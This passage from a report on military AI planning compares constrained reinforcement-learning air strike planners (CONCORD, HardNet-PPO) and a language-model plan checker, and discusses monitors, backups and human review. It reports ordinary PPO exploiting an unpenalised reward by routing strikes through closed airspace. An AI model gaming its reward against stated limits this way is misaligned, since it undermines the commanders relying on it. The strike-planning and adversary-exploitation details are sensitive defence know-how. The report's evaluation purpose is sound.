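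Testers can reduce this problem by reporting results separately for each deployment, but only for deployments they have thought of. A trained attacker may find others, although a failed search is only weak evidence that there are none to find.

### A planner that must stay within limits

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag et al., 2026) builds these statistics into the training and testing of an air mission planner. The system, CONCORD, plans strikes in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame that simulates individual aircraft, sensors and missiles. The planner makes one decision per mission. It chooses whether and when to attack the air defences, which corridors to fly, which weapons to use and whether to send decoys. It also chooses how much of the air defence may survive before the strike aircraft have to turn back. These choices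 give 8,640 possible COAs, and in many of them the aircraft never take off.

A mission breaks the limits if it loses one of its four or six crewed aircraft, if a crewed aircraft lands with less than 15 per cent of its fuel, or if one enters closed airspace. The team compared seven learning methods on five scenarios. They trained each method three times, using a different random seed and 8,000 missions each time. They then tested each resulting policy on 200 new variations of each scenario, for a total of 3,000 test missions per method.

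Ordinary PPO broke a limit in 44 per cent of cases. Of its 1,325 violations, 1,000 were flights through closed airspace. The reward did not penalise these flights, and the closed corridors scored slightly better than the open ones that the planners found.

HardNet-PPO, the team's own method, lets the policy choose only from a certified set of COAs. Five networks estimate the chance that each COA will break a limit. A COA enters the set only if the highest of the five estimates is at most 5 per cent and the planned strike route avoids closed airspace. Standing down is always in the set, so the planner always has something to recommend.

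"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in certified robustness, because the certified set depends on learned estimates rather than a proof. To improve the estimates, the planner has to try some COAs outside the set during training. After a violation, it can choose only certified COAs in that scenario for about 20 missions, which limits this exploration. The last 2,000 training missions then test the estimates without any exploration. In one run, 21 of the 400 test missions in one scenario broke a limit, so the program lowered the highest acceptable estimate there from 5 to 1.3 per cent.

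The table compares HardNet-PPO with two methods that limit only the average violation rate, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), and with two fixed rules. The "Doctrinal" rule always attacks the air defences first, keeps far from known missiles and never turns back. The worst rate is the highest rate for any one scenario and training run.

| Planner | Average reward | Missions not pressed home | Violations, recommended COA | Worst rate | Violations, COAs sampled from the policy | Worst rate |
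|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.686 | 0% | 44.2% | 100% | 42.9% | 99.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.581 | 26.7% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| CPO | 0.497 | 54.6% | 1.7% | 17.0% | 5.1% | 19.5% |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.574 | 26.3% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| "Doctrinal" rule | 0.488 | 0.4% | 31.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| Always stand down | 0.340 | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

HardNet-PPO was the only learning method whose measured violation rate stayed within 5 per cent in every scenario and run, for both recommended and sampled courses of action (COAs). In 27 of its 30 tests, there were few enough violations to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was also within 5 per cent. The other three tests had five or six violations in 200 missions, and that conclusion required no more than four.

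An average can hide a bad scenario. In one run, CPO broke a limit in 34 of 1,000 test missions, or 3.4 per cent, which is within the allowed rate. But all 34 were in one of the five scenarios, where the rate was 17 per cent. The absence of violations in the other four would not help a commander about to fly a mission in that scenario.

For the single recommended COA, PPO-Lagrangian did as well as HardNet-PPO, with 12 violations against 16. But when the team sampled other COAs from each policy, PPO-Lagrangian had 174 violations and HardNet-PPO had 19. This difference matters because military staffs normally compare several COAs before recommending one.

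### The cost of standing down

A planner that always stands down never breaks a limit, but it is useless. HardNet-PPO came close to this in two of the five scenarios. It stood down in two of its three training runs in each, although both scenarios had an effective COA within the limits. In one of them, Basin Ridge, the two runs that stood down had sent the strike in on only 58 and 64 of 1,200 exploration missions. Only 3 and 10 of those strikes stayed within the limits, so the planner never came near 59 clean trials of a good COA. Ordinary PPO found a good COA in Basin Ridge, but first went through a period when about two-thirds of its training missions there broke a limit. Violations in a simulator harm nobody, so allowing more of them might be worth the risk.

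Bagci and colleagues argue that a tool for planning courses of action (COAs) should therefore distinguish between "no acceptable COA exists" and "no COA has been certified yet". More simulation can help only in the second case. They also recommend reporting how often a planner stands down and what its missions achieve. In one run, HardNet-PPO sent its aircraft on all 200 test missions of a scenario without a violation, but they destroyed nothing. A similar COA that also attacked the air defences destroyed 87 per cent of the target value, again without a violation.

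The tests did not include threats from outside the five training scenarios. The 200 variations typically moved air defences by about 10 kilometres. In some missions the enemy kept its radars silent until the aircraft were close, and in one scenario the planner had the wrong position for a missile site. No test included falsified data or an enemy that changed its behaviour after studying the planner.

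In a scenario called North Fell, all three HardNet-PPO planners sent the strike down the same corridor in at least 85 per cent of missions. An enemy who noticed could easily exploit this by moving a missile battery there, and the measured violation rate would no longer be a reliable guide. The results are good evidence that a planner can learn to respect limits in familiar conditions, at least in this simulator.

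### Fighting the plan in simulation first

A staff can also test an individual plan against a simulated enemy before using it. Huang and colleagues' language-model planner, IFPV, includes both a rule-based check and a simulated battle. The check catches impossible orders, such as firing more missiles than an aircraft carries, and returns the plan for repair. The simulated battle shows whether a feasible plan is likely to work.

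A program tests the plan by simulating the battle repeatedly. The friendly side has to follow the plan exactly, so improvisation cannot hide the plan's faults. The enemy responds during the battle, using a language model trained on earlier simulated battles to predict where important aircraft will go and directing its defences accordingly. The program scores the plan on success, losses, ammunition, and how far the aircraft strayed from their planned routes.

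An enemy that made predictions was a somewhat harder test. Huang and colleagues tested plans from four language models at two levels of difficulty. Averaged over these eight combinations, the plans succeeded 28.5 per cent of the time against this enemy and 33.8 per cent against one that made no predictions.

A poor enemy model can make a bad plan look good. In a test of seven other plans, Huang and colleagues also tried an enemy trained without extra weight on the bombers, which were the main threat. One plan succeeded 62 per cent of the time against an enemy with no predictions, 90 per cent against the poorly trained one, and 53 per cent against the properly trained one. They suggest that decoys had misled the poorly trained enemy. Staff who tested the plan only against that enemy would have greatly overestimated its chance of success.

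The better enemy reacted to what it saw during each battle, but it was still not a worst case, because nobody trained it to beat a particular plan the way Wang and colleagues trained their attackers to beat KataGo. The simulator is also two-dimensional, and Huang and colleagues leave detecting deception to future work.

Simulation can be fast enough to use under time pressure. A mission in CONCORD's simulator takes three or four seconds of real time, so a staff could run 59 missions in about four minutes. The results would apply only to the simulated battle, in which enemy units are wherever the staff believe them to be.

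### Falling back on another plan

If a plan fails its checks, the staff need an alternative. The US guidebook for autonomous systems lists runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a complex system and switches to a trusted backup before the system breaks a limit. A conventional optimiser is an obvious backup for a learned planner, since it usually produced better routes in RAND's comparison. It is less suitable when the threat has just changed and the staff have only seconds to respond. They may then have to use a rule written in advance.

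The backup needs its own tests. CONCORD's "Doctrinal" rule lost crewed aircraft in 194 of 200 missions in Basin Ridge, although it sounds sensible and flew another scenario without any violations. The rule was written for an earlier set of scenarios and was not adapted. The same could easily happen to a backup that nobody expects to use.

A monitor that acts only after take-off may be too late. In the tests of all the learning methods, none of the 14,567 missions that stayed on the ground broke a limit. Of the 1,695 that took off but never went on to the target, 386 (23 per cent) broke one, though most of these came from a method that had failed to learn.

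An enemy may also want to trigger the backup. In CONCORD, standing down scored about 0.34, while HardNet-PPO's effective COAs averaged 0.69. An enemy that could make every COA look too dangerous, perhaps with false radar signals, would roughly halve the mission's score. Monitors should record how often they intervene, and a sudden increase should prompt someone to check the data.

An optimiser also offers no protection against false information. In the earlier example of a camouflaged ambush, the planner put the risk on the short road at 4.5 per cent when it was 25 per cent. An optimiser with the same sensor reading and assumptions would reach the same estimate and choose the same road.

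### What a human reviewer can see

Most proposals for military AI leave the final decision to a person. How much protection this gives depends on whether the fault is visible in the plan.

A reviewer with a map could have spotted a route through closed airspace, the fault behind three-quarters of PPO's violations in CONCORD, although a computer can check for this more reliably. Other faults are harder to see because they depend on the details of combat. In Basin Ridge, one COA sent the strike in low without attacking the air defences and broke no limits in 200 missions. Another used the same lane at high altitude, attacked the air defences at the same time, and lost aircraft in 192 of 200 missions. A reviewer could easily have preferred the second because it attacked the air defences.

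In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, experts ranked seven plans in nearly the same order as the simulator, swapping only the best two. A language model that scored the plans without simulating them ranked four of them differently from the simulator. Seven plans are too few to establish how good the experts were, and the simulator's order may be wrong. Huang and colleagues also report success rates for seven numbered plans in another test. If these are the same plans, the one the simulator ranked last had the highest success rate.

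The planner's confidence is a poor guide for a reviewer, as KataGo's defeats showed. A reviewer would learn more from seeing which reports the plan depends on and whether the plan would change if one of them were false.

Time pressure makes review harder. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that AI-assisted warning systems can force commanders to act faster than their experience or normal procedures allow. He recommends clear rules for using AI, human verification of lethal actions and independent investigation of failures. His article makes a policy argument and does not measure how many errors human verification would catch.

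People also tend to trust a computer's advice too much, which is known as automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* with a simulated flying task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. They did worse on the monitoring part of the task than people who had no aid.

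Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a task closer to military work by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make some reviewers less careful. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently.

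A planner that is nearly always right may make the problem worse. At HardNet-PPO's test rate of 16 violations in 3,000 missions, a reviewer would see nearly 190 plans within the limits for each one that broke a limit. Armed forces could measure how alert reviewers remain by secretly adding bad plans to exercises. A team would have to catch 59 planted plans in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses no more than 5 per cent of such plans. Reviewers could also choose a course of action themselves before seeing the planner's recommendation, although this takes time.

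Reviewing a plan does not help if the reviewer and the planner have the same false information. Suppose an automatic check and a reviewer each miss 20 per cent of bad plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent of bad plans get past both. If they miss the same plans because both rely on a map with the same decoys, 20 per cent get past both. SABER may provide some evidence on this, because DARPA intends to judge its attackers partly by how much they worsen a human supervisor's decisions.

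To catch such a plan, the reviewer needs information that did not come through the planner's system. A radio call to a unit near the road might reveal an ambush that an hour of studying the map would not. But the enemy may be listening, as the Russians were at Pokrovsk, and they would learn where the convoy is going from a question about one particular road.
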